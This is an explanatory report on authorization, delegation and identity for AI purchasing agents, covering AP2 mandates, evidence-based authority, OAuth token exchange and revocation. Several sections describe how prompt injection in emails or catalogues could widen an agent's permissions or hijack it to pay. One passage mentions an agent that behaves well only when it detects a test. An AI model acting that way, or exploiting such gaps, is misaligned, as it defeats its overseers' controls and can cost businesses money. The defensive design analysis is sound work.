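NIST is considering one standard of this type, Next Generation Access Control, for its planned demonstration. Booth and colleagues describe it as a single graph that connects users, objects, attributes and policy classes. In a simplified version for Harbour Foods, the purchasing agent would belong to a group of procurement agents, and each supplier's account would belong to a group of approved suppliers. A link between the two groups would let any of those agents order from any of those suppliers. Events can also trigger policy updates under the standard, so a break-in report could automatically remove a supplier from its group. Booth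 and colleagues consider the standard suitable for agents, but they still ask whether policies can be updated dynamically when an agent's context changes, such as when it gains a new tool.

Rules can restrict more than the final payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several ways to narrow an agent's access: limiting which tools it can see, checking whether the current step needs the tool the agent has chosen, and restricting the amount or recipient it enters, how much data comes back, and what it may pass to a sub-agent. The purchasing agent, for example, doesn't need to see the payment tool while comparing prices.

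The rules are only as reliable as the attributes they use. A stock level from the stockroom system is fairly good evidence that the office needs toner, but the agent's own claim that the order is urgent is not.

### Signed purchase mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, separates checkout mandates from payment mandates. The merchant checks the checkout mandate. The provider of the payment credential checks the payment mandate, as does the card network if there is one.

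If the employee is present, they see the finished basket and sign for that exact purchase. If the agent is to buy something later on its own, the process goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts the limits on the purchase. A separate screen that doesn't use a language model shows them to the employee, who signs them. These "open" mandates contain the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
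2. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier signs its contents and price.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket with its own key and attaches the open ones.
4. The supplier and the payment provider each check that the purchase fits the limits the employee signed. They must do this with conventional code that applies fixed rules, even if they use AI elsewhere.
5. They return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

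AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits that an employee can set on payment. Harbour Foods might use these:

| Limit | Setting | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | At most $500 | A single payment of $520 |
| Allowed payees | Three approved suppliers | A payment to anyone else |
| Recurrence | Monthly, at most 12 times | A second order in the same week |
| Budget | $3,000 in total | A seventh order of $500 |
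| Execution date | Before 31 December 2027 | A payment in 2028 |

The budget addresses a gap in the other methods because the payment provider has to keep a running total. The supplier also does not have to learn that the company was willing to pay $500, because that figure is in the payment mandate.

Someone still has to enter the numbers correctly. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, so the $500 limit should be 50000, yet one of its examples uses 100.50. It gives no unit for the budget, where its example is 1000.00. If one program wrote the budget in cents and another read it as dollars, the agent could spend a hundred times too much.

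AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore tries to limit what a deceived agent can buy. These limits are useful, but *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) shows that a valid mandate does not prove that a purchase matches the user's wishes. It also shows that constraints protect only when someone has filled them in.

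AP2 has some safeguards against misunderstanding. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent that will buy in the user's absence must first repeat back what it expects to buy, and a merchant unsure whether it can meet the request can make the user confirm. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. The alliance is using it and a related Mastercard framework as a starting point for its own specifications.

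### Tying authority to evidence

A mandate doesn't change if the agent becomes less trustworthy. For example, the purchasing agent's vendor might have tested it on model version 4.1, but it now runs on version 4.2, which nobody has tested. The employee's signature and the $500 maximum would still be valid.

"Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization", Shajari's scheme that includes the autonomy scale for trading agents, is meant to deal with such changes. A person first sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. The system then works out how much authority, up to that ceiling, the evidence currently justifies. The evidence can include test results, security monitoring, reports on market conditions, human reviews and records of the agent's behaviour.

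The system checks whether each piece of evidence is valid, meaning genuine and unexpired, and whether it is applicable, meaning it fits the present circumstances. The vendor's test of version 4.1 is still a valid record, but it may not apply to version 4.2. Evidence that passes both checks can support claims such as "this model handles spending limits reliably". The company's policy then determines how much authority those claims justify. Harbour Foods might let an agent with an untested model spend $100 instead of $500, or only draft orders.

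Authority can therefore shrink when the model changes, the evidence expires, or conditions move outside those originally tested. It can grow again when suitable evidence arrives, but never above the ceiling. The system denies any consequential action that nobody has explicitly permitted.

Every change in authority also gets a new version number, and each approved action carries the number that was current when the system approved it. This is meant to prevent a problem that Shajari takes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. A procurement agent gets authorisation for a purchase, the user's spending limit is then reduced, and the purchase goes ahead on the old authorisation. Under Shajari's scheme, the enforcement software would refuse the purchase because its version number was out of date.

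Shajari tested a prototype on an open-source trading program with a simulated stockbroker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and under normal conditions the policy let the agent trade up to $10,000 by itself. When the market moved into conditions that the evidence did not cover, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose trades. The agent regained its authority when the market returned to normal. Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, but changing a dashboard's colour theme did not. When Shajari presented an order approved before the agent's authority was reduced, the prototype rejected it before it reached the broker.

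In another test, two policies were applied to the same evidence after the same change. The cautious policy cut the agent's spending limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while the other set it at $5,000 and let live trading continue. The limit therefore depended on how much risk someone chose to accept as well as on the evidence.

These results show only that the prototype follows its rules in a handful of controlled cases, not that it prevents losses or works better than other systems that keep rechecking permissions. The developer has to declare in advance which facts each permission depends on, and the system cannot react to a change it doesn't observe. An agent that behaves well only when it detects a test could produce evidence that is valid and applicable but still misleading. Shajari acknowledges all of this, and also that the limit could change between the prototype's check and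 the broker's acceptance of an order. Preventing this would require the broker's cooperation.

Collecting good evidence is probably harder than recalculating the agent's authority, which is unlikely to be limited by computing power. The recalculation took less than four millionths of a second, although that figure comes from a different configuration and excludes the time needed to collect evidence.

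### Can software tell what a task needs?

Most of these methods rely on someone to decide what the agent needs. Doing this by hand for every task may take more effort than the agent saves, so researchers have tried to automate it.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) used 600 office tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task's label listed which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending external email. The experiment compared agents holding all 15 permissions with agents under two kinds of restriction. A role ceiling removed permissions the agent's department never needed, and a small language model then read each task description and predicted which of the remaining permissions the task required. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

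To measure the benefit, Noyan scored permissions by risk, with three points for the riskiest, two for the middle group and one for the safest. The role ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the points, and adding the model raised this to 84.4%. Most of what an agent in a given department could do was therefore unnecessary for any particular task, which is strong evidence that fixed permissions for a role are too broad.

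However, 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and would fail or have to wait for a person. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a usable system should remove needed permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks while keeping its precision high. None of the settings met that standard. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the model removed by mistake, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%.

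A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, left only 11% of tasks without all the permissions they needed. But it gave 42% of tasks at least one permission they didn't need, compared with 23% for the small model. With either model, a company would have to accept some stalled work, some excess access, or both. Noyan also measured exposure rather than attacks, so these figures don't show how many incidents the restrictions would have prevented.

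*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) also reports errors in both directions. It cites a benchmark called AuthBench, in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included others they didn't. It also cites evidence that models directing sub-agents tend to give them too much access to shared files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that evaluations should report wrongly denied actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as prevented attacks. By that standard, Noyan's experiment is more informative than one that reports only security gains.

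### Widening a permission by changing the context

If software chooses an agent's permissions by reading text, someone can widen them by writing persuasive text, which isn't possible with a static scope.

Suppose the employee forwards a supplier's email to the purchasing agent with the note "please sort this out". In the email, the supplier claims that the office's printers are unsafe and that the company must replace them all today. Software that reads the note and the email together might treat buying equipment as part of the task and grant the agent permission to do it. Noyan concedes that the model in the experiment would also grant too much permission if someone had tampered with the task description.

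PAuth is a system that derives permissions from the wording of a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that this wording can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt can contain a request for more than anyone intended. Ambiguity can cause problems even without an attacker, since "Get what we need for the conference" might mean name badges and pens, or it might include catering for 200 people.

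*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether a policy expresses what the user meant to delegate from whether the agent's actions comply with it. Signatures and fixed checks help with compliance. If software has misread the employee's request as permission to buy printers, a payment provider could correctly check the purchase against the resulting policy and still approve it.

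Noyan's model sets the permissions before the agent starts work. This is a partial defence, because a malicious sentence that the agent later finds in a catalogue can't change them. But the permissions also can't adapt if the agent finds that the supplier has discontinued the cartridge. The longer a system keeps adjusting permissions in response to what the agent finds, the more chances other people have to influence them.

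Attributes from separate systems are safer than text, but an attacker who wanted the agent to buy more toner could still try to falsify the stock count. Shajari did not test forged or suppressed evidence, and assumed that the agent could not alter the policy, the ceiling or the enforcement software.

### Keeping a fixed outer limit

One way to keep limits while permissions change is to let software adjust them only below a ceiling that a person has set. Shajari's scheme does this, as does Earned Authority, a similar design that Shajari describes, in which authority can shrink freely but needs specified evidence to be restored. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes a related rule in Progent, a system in which a language model writes an agent's permissions but any later expansion requires approval.

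The reply is largely right. If the ceiling matches the static scope the agent would otherwise have had, an attacker who completely fools the software gains only the access that scope would have given anyway. The rest of the time, the agent has less access. The drawback is that some work is wrongly blocked.

But the ceiling has to allow every legitimate task, so it may not protect much by itself. In Noyan's experiment, the role ceiling left about 72% of the weighted exposure in place. Noyan also tried banning dangerous combinations of permissions. The bans added no measurable benefit when the model was working normally. Without the model, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of what the ceilings allowed in three departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

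Checking that a new permission is within the ceiling can also be difficult. A limit of $300 is plainly within a limit of $500, but whether permission to "manage" orders is within permission to "place" them depends on how the supplier built its service. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary structured permissions. A company that uses 20 services may therefore need 20 sets of rules to enforce one ceiling.

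Some changes narrow one part of a permission and widen another. Suppose the ceiling allows orders of up to $500 from ten suppliers, and the agent can currently spend up to $500 per order with three of them. Lowering the limit to $300 while allowing all ten suppliers would stay within the ceiling, but it would let seven more companies receive money. Earned Authority requires evidence for a mixed change like this, just as it does for an expansion.

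Automatic changes within the ceiling should therefore follow different rules for reducing and restoring access. Software can reduce access on weak evidence, because a mistake usually only causes a delay. Delay can be serious for some agents, such as one that orders medicines, and an attacker might cause it deliberately. Restoring access needs stronger evidence that neither the agent nor anyone who stands to gain from its actions can write. A person with enough authority should decide whether to grant access above the ceiling.

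Harbour Foods could set the purchasing agent's ceiling at $500 an order and $3,000 a year. An order for $520 would go to the employee. After a model update, the agent could only draft orders until a signed test result for the new version restored its power to buy. An email from a supplier could never restore it. The company should be wary of raising the ceiling to $5,000 just because the automatic checks have worked well for a year, since the ceiling limits the losses if those checks fail.

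## Whose authority does an agent carry when it serves several people or calls other agents?

The $500 ceiling on the purchasing agent is easiest to enforce when the agent works alone for one employee. If it hands part of the job to another agent, or takes requests from a whole department, the service that receives the final request has to work out whose authority the request relies on. OAuth can record a chain of agents, but it does not prevent an agent from having more authority than the agent that called it, and chains that cross organisations are hard to check. An agent with several users is safest when it uses only the authority of whoever made the current request.

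### Impersonation and delegation

An agent can act for someone by impersonation or by delegation. Under impersonation, the service receives only the person's identity, so the supplier's records show an order from employee 2207. Delegation passes limited authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another, and identifies both parties to the service. The records then show an order from agent PA-0417-2291 on behalf of employee 2207.

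A borrowed password always produces impersonation, but a token can do so too if it names only the employee.

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) gives two examples from its members. At some private equity firms, AI assistants examining possible acquisitions log in to email and SharePoint as one of the partners. At some insurers, agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. An insurer whose records contain only the adjuster's login could not show a regulator which claims a person had decided. The Foundation, which develops login standards, doesn't report how common these practices are.

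Delegation also lets a service treat the two parties differently. The supplier could accept returns from the employee but not from the agent, or block the agent without locking the employee out. The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires a service to consider both identifiers when deciding whether to allow a request. It describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Its six authors work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta.

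### Token exchange for one hop

An extension of OAuth called token exchange, published in 2020, lets a program swap one token for another. Suppose the employee has logged in to Harbour Foods' systems, and the purchasing agent wants to call a price-comparison agent on the employee's behalf:

1. The purchasing agent sends the company's authorisation server two tokens. The "subject token" represents the employee, and the "actor token" proves the agent's own identity. The agent also states which service it wants to call and what it wants to do there.
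2. The server checks both tokens, and checks whether company policy lets this agent act for this employee.
3. The server issues a new token that names the employee as the subject and the purchasing agent as the actor. Only the price-comparison agent should accept it.

If the purchasing agent leaves out the actor token, the server may issue a token that names only the employee. Token exchange therefore supports both delegation and impersonation, and the company has to choose between them.

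### Token exchange for a chain

The price-comparison agent finds the cheapest basket and calls a payment agent. It could simply forward the token it received, but Kasselman and colleagues advise against forwarding tokens because it makes them easier to steal and misuse. Instead, the price-comparison agent makes its own exchange, with the received token as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token. The payment agent does the same before it contacts the payment service. The last token might contain this:

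```
{
  "iss": "harbour-foods-login",
  "sub": "employee-2207",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "price-comparison-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "PA-0417-2291" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" entry names the agent that is calling now, and the entries nested inside it name the earlier agents, with the earliest nested deepest. The payment service can read the whole chain, but under the standard it should base its decision only on the employee and the current caller. It should treat the earlier agents as information only, even if it has reason to distrust one of them, such as the price-comparison agent.

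An exchange also does not automatically reduce what the token permits. The price-comparison agent requests a scope, and the server's policy determines whether the request is granted. If Harbour Foods has written a loose policy, the third token could permit more than the first.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend a narrower credential, called a transaction token, for use inside one company's systems. The token fixes details such as the amount, so a thief who found the token for a $460 payment in a log file could not use it to pay $4,600.

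### Keeping each link within the last

The usual safeguard, which engineers call attenuation, is that each agent in a chain of delegation may have no more authority than whoever delegated to it. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, trace this requirement to the OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025), which also recommended that agents have their own identities instead of impersonating users. Singapore's rule that an agent may not exceed its user's authority is the same requirement applied to the first step in the chain, from user to agent.

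Let P₀ be the employee's permissions and L₀ the employee's spending limit per order, and number the three agents 1 to 3. The rule then requires:

P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀ and L₃ ≤ L₂ ≤ L₁ ≤ L₀

The symbol ⊆ means that every permission in the first set is also in the second. The office-supplies order satisfies both conditions:

| Link | Permissions | Limit per order |
|---|---|---|
| 0: employee | Read prices, order, pay, return goods | $1,000 |
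| 1: purchasing agent | Read prices, order, pay | $500 |
| 2: price-comparison agent | Read prices, pay | $500 |
| 3: payment agent | Pay | $460 |

Suppose the price-comparison agent mistakenly grants the payment agent permission to return goods and pay up to $600. A service with access to all four grants would allow only a payment of up to $500, because "pay" is the only permission they share and $500 is the lowest limit. If the service had access to only the last grant, it would allow the return and a $600 payment.

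The rule also creates a flaw in the example. The price-comparison agent never pays, but it must hold "pay" to pass it on. If a prompt injection in a catalogue hijacks the agent, the attacker gains the power to pay. The company could allow the agent to pass on the permission but not use it, though a hijacked agent might then pass it to the wrong place. It would be better for the purchasing agent to call the other two directly, giving one only "read prices" and the other only "pay".

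Ibrahim and Li use that arrangement in an example about writing software. A planning agent lets one sub-agent read design documents and another change the code. A malicious document could still distort the reading agent's report, but the system would block that agent from changing the code.

Spending totals need a different rule. Suppose the purchasing agent has $500 for the whole job and authorises two payment agents to spend up to $300 each. Each link passes the test because $300 is less than $500, but together the payment agents can spend $600. The company must either make the shares add up to no more than $500 or have every payment draw on one running total. A running total wastes less of the budget, but it requires a single service that tracks every payment.

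### A central map of delegations

An OAuth token records only the delegations in force when the server issued it. Ibrahim and Li of Huawei propose keeping current delegations in a central graph and consulting it whenever an agent acts. They compare this with *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 proposal by South and colleagues that adds an explicit agent-delegation token to OAuth. That proposal lets companies reuse their existing login systems, but Ibrahim and Li think tokens alone don't handle long or changing delegation chains well.

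Their graph allows six kinds of delegation. An employee could delegate all of their permissions or only some of them. They could make the delegation depend on a condition, such as the agent's location, or set a time limit. They could also limit how many times agents may pass it on, or require several people to authorise it together.

When an agent asks to open a file, the system looks for three things:

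- a person who may open the file under the company's ordinary rules
- an unbroken chain of valid delegations from that person to the agent
- an active session for the agent in the part of the organisation that the file belongs to

Ibrahim and Li prove that their system allows an agent's request only when all three are present, provided the company's existing rules meet certain conditions. They also prove that adding agents in this way doesn't change what any person can access. A company could therefore add the scheme to an existing file-sharing system without rewriting its rules for staff.

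The proof doesn't establish that each link is narrower than the last. Ibrahim and Li leave each company to define when one permission lies within another, which is often the hardest part. They also assume that every action passes through the check and that all the agents can reach one central, trusted system.

Speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. Ibrahim and Li tested artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships, on an ordinary laptop processor. In the largest file-sharing case, adding agents raised the median check time from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. The mean more than doubled, so a minority of checks became much slower. The delegation chains had at most two links beyond the first agent, so the results cover a case like the office-supplies order but not longer chains. The experiment measured delay and memory use but did not test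 resistance to attack.

### When the chain crosses organisations

Harbour Foods could run such a graph for its own agents, but the price-comparison agent might belong to a comparison website and the payment agent to a bank. Neither organisation has a reason to accept a token from Harbour Foods' server. Kasselman and colleagues propose an extra step in which the agent first exchanges its token for a signed grant meant for the other organisation's authorisation server. The agent then presents the grant to that server and receives a token that the other organisation's services accept.

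The second server must already trust the first. The OpenID Foundation argues that many present arrangements fail here because companies maintain lists of approved partners and register each other's keys by hand. It recommends that organisations publish signed descriptions of their services and keys, which others can trace to an authority they trust. The foundation has an interest in this recommendation because its own OpenID Federation standard does this, but manual lists would clearly be impractical for an agent that finds new suppliers as it works.

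Even with trust in place, the last service may be unable to check the whole chain. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that passes from a person to a personal agent, then to a specialised agent and then to an outside service's agent. The final service may receive only the name of its immediate caller, "Agent D". In the same way, the bank can't recover the earlier names if the comparison website's server drops them when it issues its own token, and even if the server keeps them, the bank must rely on that server for their accuracy.

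Permissions are difficult to compare between services, and harder to compare between organisations that divide them differently. For example, a bank may have a permission called "charge card" but none called "order".

Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, rejects the strict subset rule for this reason, giving the example of a flight-booking service that calls a payment processor. The processor has to let the booking service charge a card, which neither the traveller nor the traveller's agent could do directly. The rule would block this ordinary purchase.

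In Hardt's protocol, each person or organisation chooses a "person server" to represent it. The person server approves what its agents do and keeps a record. When the booking service needs to charge the card, it asks the traveller's person server, which checks the request against what the traveller wanted, for example an approved description such as "plan and book a trip to Japan, budget around $5k". The decision can be made by the traveller or by software acting for them, including another AI agent.

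Hardt is right that comparing the names of permissions won't work across organisations, but some limits still make sense when the names change. The traveller's budget applies to both the booking and the card payment, and a fixed check could refuse a $6,000 charge without understanding the trip. Leaving that decision to a person who approves nearly everything, or to a model that someone could mislead, would give up a dependable safeguard. It would be sensible to enforce limits on money and data at every link and use judgement for the rest.

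### When revocation arrives late

Suppose Harbour Foods withdraws the purchasing agent's permission at 10:00 because the agent has started ordering strange things. The payment agent received a one-hour token at 9:55. Unless someone notifies the payment service of the withdrawal, the payment agent can keep paying until 10:55.

Chains can make the delay longer. If each exchange issues a token valid for another hour and nobody checks for revocation, a token issued at 9:00 can produce a second at 9:59 and a third at 10:58, which works until 11:58. Hardt prevents this by requiring each new token to expire no later than the one it came from.

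Hardt's person server also records which token led to which. When it revokes one, it should follow the chain and notify the services that accept the later tokens. A service that is offline or has no address for such notices will keep accepting its token until the token expires. Most tokens in the protocol expire within an hour, but an agent's basic identity token can last up to 24 hours, and a service that accepts it directly receives no notice if it is revoked.

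Kasselman and colleagues rely on existing systems that broadcast security events, such as a suspected theft. A service that receives a notice must act on it without undue delay, but subscribing is optional. Both designs use short token lifetimes as a fallback. The OpenID Foundation recommends lifetimes of minutes for most work, but its members have seen agents at some companies use stored tokens that last four months.

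Ibrahim and Li's graph avoids most of the delay, because removing one delegation cuts off every agent below it at the next check, though no method can recover a payment that went through at 9:58. If a second employee has also delegated to the purchasing agent, the agent may keep its access through that employee's chain, and Harbour Foods has to remove both delegations.

### An agent with several users

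Suppose two employees, Ana and Ben, use the same purchasing agent. Ana may read supplier contracts and place orders of up to $1,000. Ben may read the equipment register but may not spend anything. Both may read the catalogue.

If the agent has the union of their permissions, it can do whatever either can do. Ben can then ask it to order a $900 chair, or to summarise a contract he isn't allowed to open. If it has the intersection, it can only read the catalogue, because that is all they are both allowed to do. It can't place Ana's orders or look up a printer for Ben. Larger groups make both choices worse, because each new user can only enlarge the union and shrink the intersection, which in a department of twenty might be whatever the newest trainee can see.

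An agent can also end up with the union of its users' permissions by accident. Ibrahim and Li's check lets an agent open a file if anyone with access has delegated to it, regardless of whom it is working for at that moment. If Ana and Ben have both delegated to the agent, it could open one of Ana's contracts while answering a question from Ben. Harbour Foods could prevent this by giving the agent a separate identity for each employee, or by adding a condition that names the current user.

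A better approach is to choose the authority separately for each request. The agent holds one token for Ana and another for Ben, and the surrounding software, not the model, picks the token of whoever made the request. Hardt applies this principle to services that call other services for many people. Such a service has its own identity, which isn't tied to any one person, and it obtains each token for the person whose request it is handling.

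*AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), which is unrelated to the other proposal of that name, addresses the same problem for agents that answer a company's phones. Such agents typically use a service account that can reach every customer's data, so a model that confuses two patients could send one patient's prescription to the other. A caller can't open a consent screen during a phone call, so the agent asks for details such as a full name, date of birth and the last four digits of a social security number. If the details match, the authorisation server issues a token for that customer alone. If the model gets the date of birth wrong, the combination will probably match nobody, and the server will refuse.

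This protects well against the model's mistakes but poorly against a fraudster who knows the customer's details. Call centres with human staff have the same weakness. For riskier requests, such as transferring money, Rosenberg and White propose that a human approve a token with more privileges.

An agent that uses a separate token for each user can still pass information between them through its memory. If it reads a contract for Ana in the morning and remembers the price, it may repeat the price to Ben in the afternoon without opening the contract again, so no service receives a request it could refuse. The company needs a separate memory for each user, or labels that stop the software from supplying Ana's material to the model when the agent is working for Ben.

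Group conversations need separate rules for what the agent shows and what it does. If Ana and Ben are both reading the agent's replies, those replies should contain only what both may see, which is the intersection of their permissions. The agent's actions should not be limited to that intersection, because Ana should still be able to place an order even if Ben may not. If Ben asks for a chair and Ana writes "fine by me", the agent needs Ana's authority to order it, and the model's reading of a chat message is weak evidence that she gave it. Ana should approve the order through the company's authorisation server.

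Some work has no current user, such as the monthly order of printer paper. Kasselman and colleagues let an agent obtain a token on its own behalf for such work. Its permissions should cover only that monthly order.

### Two AAuths and AIMS

The three drafts differ in how much they would change:

| | Hardt's AAuth | Rosenberg and White's AAuth | AIMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | A new protocol built around person servers | A new way to obtain an OAuth token | Guidance on combining existing standards |
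| Main use | Agents that find and call services in many organisations | Customer support by phone or text | Agents in general |
| What the service learns | Usually the person, under a pseudonym, but not the agent | The customer | The user and the agent |
| Chains of agents | The person server judges each call; tokens don't show the chain | No rules | Token exchange, transaction tokens and grants between organisations |
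| Status in early December 2026 | Individual draft, revised in September | Expired in April 2026 | Adopted by an IETF working group |

None of the three is a standard. AIMS has the firmest position, because the IETF's WIMSE working group, which covers the identity of software across multiple systems, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved the contents. Hardt's protocol has no working group at the IETF. After the IETF's 127th meeting, however, Flanagan (2026) described it in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* as an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. Rosenberg and White last revised their draft in October 2025 and left part of the procedure for obtaining a token blank.

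AIMS and Hardt's protocol differ on whether a service should know which agent is calling. Under AIMS, the service must take the agent's identity into account. In Hardt's protocol, once a person server is involved, the service learns whom the request is for and can check that it comes from the holder of a particular key, but it doesn't learn which agent is calling or who supplied it. Hardt wants people to be able to change agents without losing their accounts, and to stop services from favouring one company's agents over another's. A shop in Amazon's position could not use the protocol's token to single out Perplexity's assistant, but it would also find it harder to notice that a hundred bad orders from different customers came from the same faulty agent product.

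For agents inside one company, AIMS looks like the better choice, since the company wants to know which agent did what and probably already uses many of the standards involved. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, adapts AIMS to platforms that run many agents for each customer, so that a service can establish trust with the platform once. But AIMS inherits the weaknesses of token exchange in long chains. Hardt's proposal handles those more thoroughly, though it requires a new kind of server that would hold a great deal of information about everyone who used it.

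### Tracing an action to a human decision

Suppose the payment service has paid $460 to the wrong supplier, and Harbour Foods wants to know who authorised the payment. To find out, the company needs records like these, each of which refers to the one before. Tokens A, B and C are the three tokens from the chain of exchanges.

| Time | Who keeps the record | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Harbour Foods' authorisation server | Employee 2207 approved "reorder office supplies, at most $500" |
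| 9:01 | Same | Issued token A to the purchasing agent, under the 9:00 approval |
| 9:04 | Same | Exchanged A for B, for the price-comparison agent |
| 9:05 | Same | Exchanged B for C, for the payment agent, with a $460 limit |
| 9:06 | Payment service | Paid $460 to Northway Supplies, using C |

An investigator starts with the payment and works back from C to B to A to the employee. If the 9:04 entry didn't mention A, the trail would stop at the price-comparison agent. The records should identify tokens by a number or a hash, because anyone who read a log containing the tokens themselves might be able to use them. Kasselman and colleagues also require logs to reveal tampering and to cover any later action to reduce an agent's access.

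The first entry is the most important and probably the easiest to get wrong. It should hold the exact words the employee saw, because "approved: yes" doesn't show what they agreed to. It should also come from a source other than the agent. Under AIMS, a click on "approve" in the agent's own window counts as authorisation only once the authorisation server has turned it into a grant. The server then has its own record of the decision, which a hijacked agent can't fake.

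Hardt protects the wording of the approved task more directly. The person server stores the approved description of the task, which Hardt calls a mission, and computes a hash of it. Tokens issued for the mission carry the hash. If Harbour Foods later claimed it had approved only paper and toner, a supplier that had kept the token could check the claimed text against the hash. When the work changes, the agent records an update and leaves the description unchanged, so an investigator has to read both.

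Hardt leaves the chain of agents out of the tokens, arguing that a service has no dealings with the earlier agents and can't judge them. An earlier version included the chain. The change protects the buyer's privacy, but a supplier in a dispute now has to ask the buyer's person server who was involved. If Harbour Foods runs that server itself, the supplier has to rely on its opponent's records.

A complete chain of tokens shows that the price-comparison agent had permission to call the payment agent, but not why it chose Northway. To find out why, the company also needs the catalogue text and messages that each agent received, which might reveal a prompt injection. The person server also has no record of what an agent does on the agent's own computer unless the agent reports it. Hardt accepts that a mission's list of approved tools therefore only records what the person agreed to, and cannot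 stop the agent from using other tools.

Fuller records also add to the privacy risk that Flanagan describes. Hardt's person server reduces this risk by giving each service a different pseudonym for the same person, though the server can still link the pseudonyms. The IETF meeting in San Francisco included an exploratory session on delegation and traceability for agents, so common rules for such records are still at an early stage.

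Nobody approves each monthly paper order individually, so the records have to show who wrote the standing instruction. Harbour Foods must keep that instruction, with its date and its author's name, for as long as anyone might dispute an order placed under it.

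## When is an agent still the same agent?

Harbour Foods' logs may record two orders from agent PA-0417-2291, one in March and one in November. In between, the vendor may have replaced the model, an employee may have rewritten the instructions, and the agent may have saved hundreds of notes about suppliers. Whether the same agent placed both orders depends on what the identifier refers to. It is usually the same agent for the purpose of deciding who pays for a mistake, because the same company is responsible for both orders, but after such changes it often doesn't deserve the trust it had earned by March.

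### What an identifier can refer to

PA-0417-2291 could be the name of any of these:

- the model, such as version 4.1 of Model M
- the configured product: the model together with the instructions and tools that Harbour Foods has given it
- the running instance: the program on one server, from when someone starts it until it stops
- the session: one conversation or task
- the role, which is to reorder office supplies for the procurement department

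Existing proposals disagree about what an agent's identifier should refer to. Chan and colleagues would give an ID to each session, which they call an instance. The Cloud Security Alliance wants a permanent identifier for each agent instance. OAuth identifies the client program, but Flanagan reports from the IETF's San Francisco meeting that engineers have not always been precise about whether "client" means a piece of software or one running instance of it.

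*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how hard it can be to count AI agents. In its hypothetical case, a user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a service built on another company's model and a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

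### Five changes to the purchasing agent

The table shows whether each candidate stays the same through five changes to the purchasing agent. The configured product counts as new whenever someone changes its model, instructions or tools.

| Change | Same model? | Same configured product? | Same running instance? | Same session? | Same role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | No | No | Yes, if the model runs on the vendor's server | Yes, if the switch comes mid-task | Yes |
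| Edited instructions | Yes | No | Yes, unless the edit needs a restart | Usually not; the edit applies from the next session | Yes, unless the job changes |
| Added tool | Yes | No | Yes, unless the tool needs a restart | Usually not | Yes, unless the job changes |
| Accumulated memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; each session is new but inherits the notes | Yes |
| A hundred parallel copies | Yes | Yes | No, a hundred instances | No, at least a hundred sessions | Yes, if they share one job |

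Suppose the vendor moves the agent to a new model version. If PA-0417-2291 identifies the role, the agent keeps its spending power and its track record. If it identifies the model or the configured product, this is a new agent that should start with neither. A single record can hide a problem. If the agent made 10 mistakes in 1,000 orders on version 4.1 and 2 in its first 20 on version 4.2, its overall error rate is 1.2%, but its rate since the update is 10%. Twenty orders are too few to prove the new version is worse, but the higher error rate is a good reason to keep its spending limit low for now. Harbour Foods is responsible to its suppliers for mistakes by either version. It may have a claim against the vendor for an unannounced update, but only if it can show when the update happened.

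If an employee changes an agent's instructions from "choose the cheapest supplier" to "choose the fastest", the agent may spend much more, and the vendor isn't to blame. The company therefore needs to keep every version of the instructions with its author and date. The $500 limit can stay, since the payment system enforces it whatever the instructions are, but the agent's record of finding low prices no longer predicts much. If the new instructions tell the agent to negotiate contracts, it has a new role, and its old permissions shouldn't carry over.

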